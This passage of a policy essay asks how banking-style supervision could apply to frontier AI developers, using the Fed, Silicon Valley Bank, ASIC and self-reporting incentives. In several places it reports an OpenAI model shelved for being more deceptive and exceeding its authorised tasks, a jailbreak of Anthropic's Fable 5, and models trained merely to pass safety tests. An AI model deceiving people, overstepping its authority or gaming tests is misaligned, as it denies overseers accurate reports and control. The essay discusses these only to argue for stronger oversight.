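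Meetings help fill the gaps. Eisenbach and colleagues give an example of a question bank supervisors ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Supervisors may ask several people at the bank the same question, since inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. At an AI developer, a supervisor could separately ask the head of safety, the product manager and the engineer who ran the tests whether a model was ready. Their answers could reveal that the engineer had doubts that never reached the product manager, which a test report would not show.

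When the team can't resolve a concern through reading and conversation, it can open a targeted examination. It sends the bank a letter asking for information and writes a memo listing the questions and how it will answer them. Staff then test the bank's practices, often by checking individual transactions against the bank's policies. They present the results at a closing meeting and send a formal report. This can be slow, so teams often prefer a less formal version with similar meetings, data requests and tests. Examinations of single companies took up about 13% of the teams' working time in 2014, and the less formal version took 11%.

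Suppose a developer says that it monitors every AI agent working on its research and that a person reviews anything suspicious. Examiners could pick 200 sessions at random, look for actions that should have raised an alarm, and check whether anyone reviewed them. They could also rerun a safety test whose result looked too good. Outside specialists could do some of this work, and may do parts of it better than government staff. The examiners would mainly judge whether the company can find and control its own risks. Similarly, the Fed leaves banks to manage their own risks and checks that they have good processes for doing so.

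About half of the teams' work compared several companies. In one annual programme, the Fed reviewed how large banks planned their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Thirty-three banks took part in 2016, and the Fed could restrict a bank's dividends if it objected to the bank's plan. An AI supervisor could ask every developer how it would detect an employee copying model weights, or test every developer's safeguards with the same set of attempts to get round them. Such comparisons would quickly show which company was furthest behind. They would be less useful for deciding what is safe enough, because even the best of five or ten companies may be bad.

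### Findings and follow-up

If the team finds a weakness, it normally writes to the board or one of its committees. The Fed calls the mildest findings "matters requiring attention", and uses a more urgent category for serious risks, significant breaches of the law and problems that a bank has failed to fix. The next level is a confidential agreement, which covers several weaknesses and often restricts the bank until it has dealt with them. Formal actions, such as orders and fines, are usually public. Supervisors can start at any of these levels. Eisenbach and colleagues counted what the largest companies supervised by the New York Fed received between January 2011 and November 2014, with the counts rounded to the nearest ten.

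| Action | Number issued | Average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | 1.4 years |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | 1.0 year |
| Confidential agreement | 20 | Nearly all still open |
| Formal action | 20 | 0.5 years |

Only about one action in 75 was formal. Across a dozen companies, findings averaged roughly 30 per company per year, so receiving one was routine. The bank would usually write a plan for fixing the problem, and the team would review the plan, follow its progress and test the result. Before closing a finding, the team asked whether the fix would last. The year's work also contributed to a confidential rating from 1 to 5, and a poor rating could restrict a bank's mergers and growth.

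The slow repairs are a problem for anyone who wants to copy this system for AI. Even the matters requiring immediate attention took a year on average. The true averages are probably longer, because the table covers only closed cases, and about half of the ordinary findings were still open. A year may be acceptable for rebuilding a bank's risk database, but an AI developer could release several models in that time, each with the same weakness. An AI supervisor would therefore need to attach temporary limits to its findings much more often than the Fed did. For example, it might bar AI agents from changing the code that trains the next model until the company repairs its monitoring.

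### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

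OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. It appears to have decided well, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which counts against the view that a company in a race will always release. That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But the decision the public knows about was a cautious one. If the model had done slightly better, or if OpenAI had lowered the standard a little, OpenAI might have released it without anyone outside the company hearing that the release had been in question.

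A supervisor with a team at OpenAI would have seen the results as they came in. The supervisor would probably have first asked when OpenAI set the standard and whether anyone proposed changing it after seeing the scores. Other questions would have been how the company measured deception and whether the model did equally badly when staff repeated the test. The supervisor would have wanted the raw transcripts and the papers that went to senior managers, as well as the scores.

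Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but it doesn't stop employees from using it. A model that deceives people and exceeds its authority could do more damage inside the company, where it may have access to code and research, than in a customer's chat window. A supervisor's more important questions would therefore have been whether GPT-6.1 Astra was already doing internal work, what it could access, and whether OpenAI had since withdrawn any of that access.

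OpenAI had already chosen to delay the release, so a supervisor with the powers that Wills proposes would not have needed to order a delay. The supervisor could have required changes to the system and, if the law also covered internal use, barred the model from sensitive work until OpenAI understood the problem. It could have asked the other developers whether their new models showed the same behaviour. If OpenAI had decided to release the model anyway, the supervisor could have ordered a delay, though it might have misread the tests and held back a useful model unnecessarily.

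The follow-up would have been just as important. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A company can improve a score by removing the cause of bad behaviour or by training the model until it passes that test, and the new score alone won't show which it did. Supervisors usually ask whether a fix will last, and one way to find out here is to test the new model in situations the company didn't use in training.

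### Whether supervision changes behaviour

Comparing closely supervised banks with the rest can easily make supervision look useless or harmful, because supervisors spend more time on the banks that worry them. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which it hasn't changed since it drew them under a 1913 law. Because of these boundaries, a medium-sized bank can be one of the largest in its district, while a very similar bank elsewhere ranks much lower.

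In a 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues used supervisors' time records to check that a bank's size rank within its district affects how much attention it gets. The top banks in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and supervisory ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not near the top of their own districts, using data from 1991 to 2014.

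The banks that received more attention were safer. Their share of troubled loans was 0.48 percentage points lower, or about 25%, and their profits varied about 40% less from quarter to quarter. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings. The gap was wider in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and didn't grow more slowly, although some earlier studies found that tougher supervisors did slow lending.

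The difference in bad loans is only marginally significant, and share prices show the same pattern less clearly. Hirtle and colleagues also can't tell which of the supervisors' actions helped. They think the attention may have strengthened risk managers in arguments with the rest of the bank. If so, it might also help a safety team in an argument with a product team about a release date. But the study had to leave out the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier AI developers, because there were no similar banks to compare them with.

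*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies what happened when supervision of some American savings and loan associations almost disappeared while the rules stayed the same. These associations mostly took deposits and lent for house purchases, and regional offices supervised them. In September 1983, the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas because of political influence and a better airport, not the state of the local lenders. According to a 2018 version of the paper, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned rather than move, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions.

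Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered institutions in this district with those elsewhere, before and after the move:

effect = (change in the affected district) − (change in other districts)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything nationwide, such as new legislation. The share of assets in riskier property investments, such as loans to developers, rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district on average, and by more than 7 points more by the end of 1985. Early in 1986, other districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing.

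The affected institutions also grew 15–21% faster than the others. Their reported capital improved slightly relative to other institutions through accounting devices, while their real capital fell by about 1% of assets. Anyone reading the reported figures would have thought the institutions were getting safer. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that roughly 24 additional institutions eventually failed, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. That estimate takes several more steps than the others and is much less certain.

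Falling oil prices are the most obvious alternative explanation, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. But Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor, both produced little oil. In slides for a 2019 conference, Kandrac and Schlusche show that risky investments still rose by about 5 percentage points more in Arkansas than in Missouri. Commercial banks in the affected district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no such change. The main remaining complication is that a separate group of examiners, who checked the institutions' books, also did fewer examinations after the move, so the study measures the loss of both kinds of oversight.

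This study is probably the more useful of the two for thinking about AI. The institutions lost most of their supervisors while their written rules stayed the same, and they took more risk while reporting better numbers. A developer with a published safety framework but no supervisor has similar opportunities to do so.

However, we can infer very little about AI from the size of the effect. Many of the savings institutions had hardly any capital left to lose, and government insurance protected their depositors, so they had unusually strong reasons to gamble. Their supervisors also knew what a risky investment looked like. Until 1980, a federal formula required capital of 3% against an ordinary home loan and 8% against a loan for property development. AI models have no such formula, and borrowed examiners who spent six weeks at a developer might not know what to look for. Bad loans are also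 common enough to count, but nobody can yet measure whether supervision makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Even in banking, supervisors can find a problem and fail to get it fixed in time, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023.

### Judging safety without agreed measures

The lack of such a table is a serious objection to supervising AI at all. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that bank supervisors anticipate most bank failures quite accurately. Capital ratios and a long record of failed banks presumably make this easier. An AI supervisor would have neither, and might spend years asking for changes that made no difference while missing the one that mattered.

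Supporters of supervision reply that the lack of good measures is a reason to prefer supervision to fixed rules, because rules depend on good measures more than supervisors do. A supervisor can change its questions within a month. If a legislature writes today's best test for deception into law, developers will have to keep passing it even after researchers find its flaws, and they may stop looking for a better one.

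Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, similarly recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and urgently build up their own expertise. More of the requirements could become specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers can cope with the uncertainty, which seems reasonable for companies this large.

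The reply shows that supervision would cope better than rules, but not that it would cope well, so Wills's last condition, that supervision could actually succeed, remains open. Even without an agreed measure of safety, a supervisor can tell if a company ignored its own threshold or tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released, or if two developers drew opposite conclusions from similar tests. It can also ask the company for a safety case, which is its full argument that a model is safe, and look for the weakest step. These checks would catch carelessness and dishonesty, but they would do much less about a danger that every developer's tests had missed.

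Supervisors might get better at this. After a few years they would have a private record of what several companies' safety teams had worried about, what the companies did in response, and which worries turned out to be justified. Nobody has such a record now, and it would be a good basis for developing the metrics that supervisors lack. Until then, much would depend on the judgement of individual officials. When a bank disputes a finding about its capital, both sides can point to a number. A developer that disputes a finding about deception would often have only its own experts' opinion against the supervisor's, and the supervisor could delay the release while they argued.

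## How supervisory discretion goes wrong

Officials with discretion can fail to use it, or they can use it badly. Bank supervisors have mostly made the first mistake. They notice a weakness, write to the bank about it and wait. Imposing something drastic without proper reasons seems rarer in banking, but the American government came close to doing so with an AI developer in June 2026. It is difficult to guard against both mistakes. An extra layer of approval can protect a company from a rash order, but it also delays an order that the public badly needs.

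### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. The bonds were very unlikely to default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year the bank reported equity of about $15 billion, but Tarullo notes that it was about minus $3 billion at market prices. Federal insurance covered only 6% of the deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as they doubted the bank. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

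At the end of April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, written by staff who had not supervised the bank. It shows that the supervisors had found many problems. They had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Twelve of the 31 were classed as more urgent.

| Date | What happened |
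|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2021 | Supervisors rate the bank satisfactory every year, and its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money) strong |
| November 2021 | A new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | The team issues three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | The bank fails its own liquidity stress test, and supervisors accept that the shortfall is only "operational" |
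| July–August 2022 | Supervisors tell the board about, and then formally issue, the first downgrade since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | The team issues a finding on how the bank models interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | The team warns senior officials that customers have moved out a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | The bank fails while supervisors are still working on a further downgrade and an informal agreement |

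The open findings also show where supervisors focused. Fifteen of the 31 concerned information technology, data security or outside suppliers. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, one of the main causes of the bank's failure, and supervisors issued it about eight months after rates began to rise. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised them only as advice. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that examiners should have looked closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's bonds.

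The bank's reaction to its own warnings was probably the most alarming sign. It had exceeded its internal limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. After it failed the liquidity tests, it also made the assumptions in those tests less demanding. An AI developer that failed its own safety test and then rewrote the test would be doing much the same thing, and a supervisor who saw that should treat it as an emergency.

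### Why nobody forced a change

According to the Federal Reserve, the failed stress test of July 2022 breached a binding regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. But the supervisors had discretion over whether to treat the shortfall as a breach, and they used it to accept the bank's explanation.

Elsewhere the problem was delay. In late 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, which would normally have led to an informal enforcement action. But the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months before. Officials decided they didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade and waited for another examination. They issued the rating the following August. Staff then prepared an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs. Preparing it took more than seven months because it had to go through several offices and a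 state agency, and the bank failed before receiving it.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that the culture had changed after 2018. No written policy required it, but they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before they criticised one. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Resources were also short. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank between 2017 and 2019 even as it grew, and about eight people covered it until 2021, when it passed $100 billion in assets and became subject to closer supervision. (The Federal Reserve had raised that threshold from $50 billion in 2018, which delayed the closer supervision by at least three years.)

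The reviewers acknowledge that they worked quickly and with hindsight. They were also more willing to blame weak supervision than supervision of the wrong things. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and lost sight of basic financial risks. Banks have an interest in saying this, but the list of open findings gives it some support. A tougher team with the same priorities might have forced the bank to fix its passwords without preventing its failure.

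### Why Tarullo expects it to happen again

In July 2026 Tarullo argued that failures like this one will recur even under leaders who want strict supervision. One reason is that nobody has told supervisors how safe a bank should be. Congress asks them to keep banks safe and sound, but that can't mean perfectly safe, because a bank that took no risks would hardly lend. So a supervisor who wants more from a bank that already meets its capital rules has no agreed standard to point to.

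Tarullo suggests that supervisors take their standard for acceptable risk from the rules. Capital requirements reflect a judgement about how much risk society will accept in return for more lending, and supervisors should stop banks from undermining that judgement while technically complying. For example, early international rules required no capital against a promise to lend for up to a year, so banks made many of these promises last just under a year. Supervisors inside the banks could see that the risk was higher than regulators had assumed when they wrote the rule.

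This would be much harder for AI. No American statute sets a level of catastrophic risk that a developer may run, so supervisors have no legislative judgement to protect. They would have to choose the level themselves. Tarullo accepts that bank supervisors must make such choices where no rule applies. A legislature could at least state the trade-off it wants, though nobody could yet measure whether a model met it.

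Supervisors are also hard to oversee. A bank knows when officials ask too much of it and can complain to their superiors or to Congress, but hardly anyone outside can tell when supervision is too lax. The damage from lax supervision may not appear for years, and in good times few voters want less lending. In 2006, when the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties attacked it at a hearing as a threat to growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with heavy losses on such loans. Even other officials may not notice poor supervision. Staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, and commended the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank for its ability.

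Tarullo argues that good management can make this worse. Senior officials can't watch every examination, so they set priorities, which over time become a checklist. Working through the list is safe, but an examiner who neglects it to pursue an odd feature of a particular bank risks a reprimand, or a rebuff that the bank may hear about, after which the bank will take that examiner less seriously. The many supervisors Tarullo has asked about this over the years generally answered that their bank would probably not fail, whereas ignoring the leadership's priorities would get them into trouble immediately. The list also gives them a reason to send banks findings about trivial matters, to show that they have checked. A bank can therefore have good reason to complain about its supervisors even when they are missing a problem that will ruin it.

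Those conversations are anecdotal, as Tarullo says, and the published case files come almost entirely from banks that failed. Broader studies of banking are more favorable, and show that supervisors foresee most failures. But foresight isn't enough, and three of the country's 25 largest banks failed within about two months in 2023. An AI supervisor would be even more exposed to the checklist problem, since the most important dangers may be ones nobody has listed. It would help to reserve part of each team's time for questions it chooses itself, and to make clear that nobody will be penalized for asking one that turns out to be unimportant.

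### Australia's attempt to litigate first

Australia has tried a different remedy for timid officials, which is to have them take companies to court. Its Royal Commission into misconduct in banking and financial services, led by the former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne, delivered its final report in February 2019. The inquiry heard that financial firms had charged customers, including some who had died, for advice they never received. Hayne was scathing about the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the agency responsible for conduct under the country's twin-peaks system. ASIC rarely sued large companies. It usually sought an agreement first, and often accepted a modest payment or a promise to improve.

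Hayne told ASIC to start instead by asking "why not litigate?" He wanted officials to consider first whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach, and to have a good reason if they decided it shouldn't. He didn't expect ASIC to take every breach to court. He also wanted it to separate its enforcement staff from those who dealt with companies routinely, because it is awkward to sue people you meet regularly.

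ASIC had already adopted the slogan in late 2018, after Hayne's interim report, and set up a separate Office of Enforcement in 2019. It brought more cases against large institutions, with mixed results. The best-known loss was against Westpac, one of the four biggest banks, over how it checked whether people could afford their home loans. The two sides had agreed on a A$35 million penalty, but a judge refused to approve it because they hadn't properly established how Westpac had broken the law. ASIC went to trial, lost in 2019 and lost again on appeal in 2020.

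Critics said that suing first was slow and expensive, and that it made companies defensive when ASIC needed them to be frank. In 2021 the government told ASIC to do more to support economic recovery. Under a new chair, ASIC dropped the slogan and said it would use all its powers. Three years later a Senate committee criticised it for investigating and prosecuting too little. But the Westpac case doesn't show that litigating was a mistake, because banks learned from it what the law required, which they wouldn't have learned from an A$35 million settlement.

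Hayne's question is useful because it makes officials justify doing nothing, whereas at Silicon Valley Bank they had to justify acting. An AI supervisor could adopt a version of it without going to court very often. If a developer missed a deadline for repairing a safeguard, the next sanction would follow unless a named official explained in writing why it shouldn't. Tarullo thinks fixed deadlines for deciding whether to escalate would help a little, mainly because they would show who had failed to act.

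### Capture

Some officials hold back because they have come to serve the industry. Researchers distinguish two ways this happens. Under material capture, officials go easy on a company because they hope to gain something from it, usually a better-paid job. Under cultural capture, officials spend their days with clever, well-paid people who know more than they do, and gradually start to see problems as the company does, even if nobody has promised them anything.

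Both risks look serious for AI. Frontier developers pay far more than the civil service, and few people have the skills for either job. Many of the best candidates for a supervisory team would be former employees of the companies and would have friends there. A supervisor might also sincerely believe, as many staff at these companies do, that it is better for a careful company to reach the next level of capability first, which could make the supervisor reluctant to delay that company.

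The evidence from banking gives more reason to worry about cultural capture than about supervisors being lenient in the hope of a job. Tarullo cites a 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, which found that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise, especially when enforcement becomes tougher. That doesn't fit the idea that banks reward officials for leniency, and Tarullo adds that a bank would presumably rather hire a rigorous examiner than a compliant one. But an AI developer that wants to weaken its supervisor might do so by hiring away the few staff who understand its models, without asking any of them for a favour.

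### Whether the remedies work

Wills lists several protections that banking and nuclear regulators have tried. They include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, barring them for several years from working for a company they supervised, examining one issue across several companies, and making more than one agency responsible for each company. He also mentions moving work away from companies' offices, outside reviews of the supervisors, hiring people with varied views, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case.

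The best evidence on any of these comes from *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi. Many American banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns leading examinations on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule is fixed, federal examiners don't arrive only when a bank is in trouble, so *Inconsistent Regulators* could compare how the two agencies rated the same bank under the same rules.

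Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading them more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans and held more capital. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures. The paper found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banks. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources.

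This is good evidence that who examines a company affects the result, and that alternating agencies can expose a lenient one. It is weaker evidence that overlap makes companies safer, because the lenient agency undid some of the strict one's work. The finding about local economies is a reason to be careful about leaving AI supervision to California alone, because the companies employ many people and pay a lot of tax there.

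The same remedies had mixed results at Silicon Valley Bank. A new team of supervisors took over in 2021 and within months found basic faults in the bank's liquidity management, which the previous team had rated as strong. Rotation should achieve this, but the new team needed time to understand the bank and hesitated to contradict a recent rating. The bank also had two supervisors, the Federal Reserve and a California agency, and passing the draft agreement between them took time. According to the Federal Reserve, officials also seem to have held back a stronger message on liquidity partly because they were waiting for a review comparing several banks in 2023.

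Outside review also failed, possibly because the reviewers weren't independent. The headquarters staff who graded the San Francisco office also took part in its decisions about the bank, so they were partly grading their own work.

These remedies can still help, but some suit AI much better than others. Comparing companies seems the most promising, because it requires few extra people and would show whether one developer was getting easier treatment. Rotating supervisors is also worthwhile, but five years is a very long time in AI, and a team that moved every two years would constantly be learning a new company's systems. I would be warier of long cooling-off periods, because an engineer who could not return to any frontier developer for several years might never join the government. A shorter ban covering only the company the engineer had supervised would deter fewer good recruits.

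Tarullo places the most hope in AI. An agency's model would read everything that supervisors receive and flag anything odd, and staff would have to record what they did about each flag. This would address the checklist problem fairly directly, since an examiner would no longer need courage to raise an unlisted concern. In supervising frontier developers, however, one of the supervised companies would probably have built the model, a complication Tarullo had no reason to consider.

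### The order to suspend Fable 5

The United States had no supervisor for frontier AI in June 2026, but officials still stopped a model. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with guardrails that limited its ability to hack computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

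According to InfoQ (2026), the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose security team had reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

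The government may have been right to act. Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding security flaws, and if anyone could get the same help from Fable, a delay of even a few weeks could have been dangerous. Supervisors can take longer than that, as those at Silicon Valley Bank did on a single draft. But export controls suited the problem badly. Because they concern foreigners, the letter forbade a foreign engineer at Anthropic to use the model to help fix the jailbreak, but did not forbid an American criminal to use the jailbreak. It also applied to only one company. A supervisor could have tried the same jailbreak on every developer's models within days and found out whether Anthropic's defence was true.

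The two sides ended the dispute by negotiation. According to Fortune (2026), Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required developers to get approval before releasing a model. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones.

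Those promises might be sensible, but Anthropic made them under great pressure. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public less than two weeks before the order, and its newest products were unavailable. It was also suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the order, but the public cannot rule it out because the procedure was secret.

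OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of administration-approved partners at the government's request, without a letter ordering it to. Sam Altman said wider access would follow, and the company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Such a request is even harder to challenge than an order, because the company formally makes the decision itself. Bank supervisors have long relied on requests too, but they do so under statutes that define who the supervisors are and what their purpose is.

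### Secrecy and the courts

The government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security pointed out. The most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

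Lawyers disagreed about how well this power fitted the case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. The Harvard Law Review's blog was more sceptical. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

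Anthropic would have struggled to get a quick court ruling. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A company that can get its product back in two or three weeks by negotiating also has little reason to spend a year in court. The agreement therefore left the legal question unresolved for the next developer.

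Courts don't restrain ordinary bank supervision much either. A bank that receives informal advice may have no decision to appeal, and it generally can't publish what it was told. A bank that did sue would still have to deal with the same officials afterwards. Tarullo finds that judges have not so far seriously obstructed supervisors, though he thinks the present Supreme Court might eventually do so.

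A good supervisory statute could reduce the danger of another Fable order. Congress could give officials milder powers, such as ordering a developer to fix a particular safeguard or to block a category of requests. It could require written reasons within a few days, make an emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended it, and let the judge see classified evidence. Officials could still act at short notice. Congress would also have to require officials to use these powers instead of export law, or a future administration could send another private letter.

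### Cuts to bank supervision

Even a well-drafted statute depends on the people who run the agency. Since 2025, President Trump's appointees have cut back American bank supervision, mostly without changing the underlying statutes. Tarullo records that the Federal Reserve announced plans in October 2025 to reduce its supervision staff by 30%. The agencies' leaders told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to banks' internal processes. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began to require specific approval for any examination that compares several banks, although such examinations are one of the better protections against capture.

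Tarullo calls this sort of change stealth deregulation. An agency has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it can weaken a capital rule, but its leaders can weaken supervision by demanding more proof before they approve an action, and outsiders may never learn what examiners stopped looking for. Tarullo is hardly neutral, since he helped run the stricter system as a governor of the Federal Reserve, but he agrees with the new leaders that supervisors had sometimes fussed over procedure. It is too early to know how the cuts have affected banks' safety.

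In November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed despite a deficient rating for governance and controls, if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank had that combination of ratings in August 2022, seven months before it collapsed, so it would have counted as well managed under the new system.

Congress tried to protect financial regulators from this kind of political control by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Tarullo expects the ruling to reach most other agencies, though probably not the Federal Reserve. A new federal AI supervisor would therefore almost certainly answer to the president, who could tell it to ignore one developer's weak safeguards or hold up another's release. Funding the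 supervisor through industry fees would protect it from budget cuts by Congress, but not from cuts by its own leaders. The bank agencies already fund themselves, and their own leaders made the cuts.

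## Combining cooperation with the threat of penalties

An AI supervisor would rely on a developer's staff to speak frankly, and engineers will say less if their answers might be used in a lawsuit. If officials passed everything they heard to the Attorney General, the developer's lawyers would soon attend every meeting, staff would stop writing frank memos, and the company might avoid tests that could produce evidence against it. But if officials promised never to act on what they heard, a company could admit that a safeguard was broken without having to fix it.

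Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators will have limited access to information and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. If both are true, regulators need developers to be candid but can't count on their goodwill, so they have to make honesty in developers' interest.

### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient an agency has to be before people will report their own breaches. They added one choice to Becker's model of deterrence. A company that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a sanction R for certain, or it can keep quiet and pay the full fine F with probability p. If it cares only about its average costs, it reports when

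R ≤ pF

If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, a company that hides a violation will pay $200 million on average, so the penalty for a company that reports itself must be no higher than that to encourage reporting. If officials raise the chance of detection to 50%, they can charge up to $500 million and still get the report.

| Chance of detection | Most that a reporting company can be asked to pay | Discount on the $1 billion fine |
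|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | 95% |
| 20% | $200 million | 80% |
| 50% | $500 million | 50% |
| 90% | $900 million | 10% |

An 80% discount for confessing doesn't have to weaken deterrence. If R is exactly $200 million, a company considering a violation expects to lose $200 million whether it later confesses or not. A developer that could gain $300 million by skipping a safeguard would still skip it, as it would have done without the discount. If the chance of detection were 50%, it would comply, because confessing and staying silent would then each cost $500 million. A larger discount than necessary does weaken deterrence. If officials charged only $50 million, a developer could gain $100 million by breaking a rule, confess immediately and keep $50 million.

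Self-reporting saves public money because the regulator doesn't have to look for the companies that confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, an agency can design a scheme with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour and costs less to run. The cost of processing reports can cancel the saving when there are many small offences, such as illegal left turns, but this hardly matters with ten developers. Arun Malik, an economist who independently published a similar analysis in 1993, found that self-reporting lets a regulator audit companies less often but requires it to punish them more often, since every company that confesses pays something.

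For AI, the early warning is probably worth more than the saving. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that prompt news of a toxic spill can help to limit the damage. Prompt news of stolen model weights, or of a model that has escaped from a test, can help in the same way.

Two refinements of the model matter for AI. First, the discount for confessing should shrink as officials gather evidence, because a company that already expects to be caught needs less encouragement to confess. A developer that reports a theft on the day it discovers it should get a much larger discount than one that waits until investigators have asked for its logs. Second, the agency should keep examining companies that confess to minor offences, because they may be hiding worse ones. If a developer reports a brief lapse in its monitoring, for example, the agency should still check what the developer's models did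 during the lapse.

Kaplow and Shavell also explain why many offenders stay silent. Often the discount for reporting is too small. Some offenders underestimate the risk of punishment or don't know they have done anything wrong, and others have good reason to think nobody will catch them. This last reason is a serious problem with AI developers, because they know their own systems far better than officials do. If officials set the reporting sanction at $200 million because they detect a fifth of all breaches, a developer that puts its own chance of being caught at 5% will keep quiet.

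### Protecting what companies disclose

The formula leaves out everyone except the agency. A company that reports a breach may also face lawsuits from customers, shareholders and other governments. Suppose these would cost L, and that they follow whether the company confesses or the agency catches it. Reporting now costs R + L, while silence costs p(F + L) on average, so the company reports when

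R ≤ pF − (1 − p)L

If L is $300 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the right-hand side is minus $40 million, so the agency would have to pay the company to confess. If the chance of detection is 50%, the agency could charge $350 million. Under SB 53, where F is at most $1 million per violation, even a small risk of other lawsuits outweighs anything the state could offer. Other developers will presumably remember that California sued OpenAI after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

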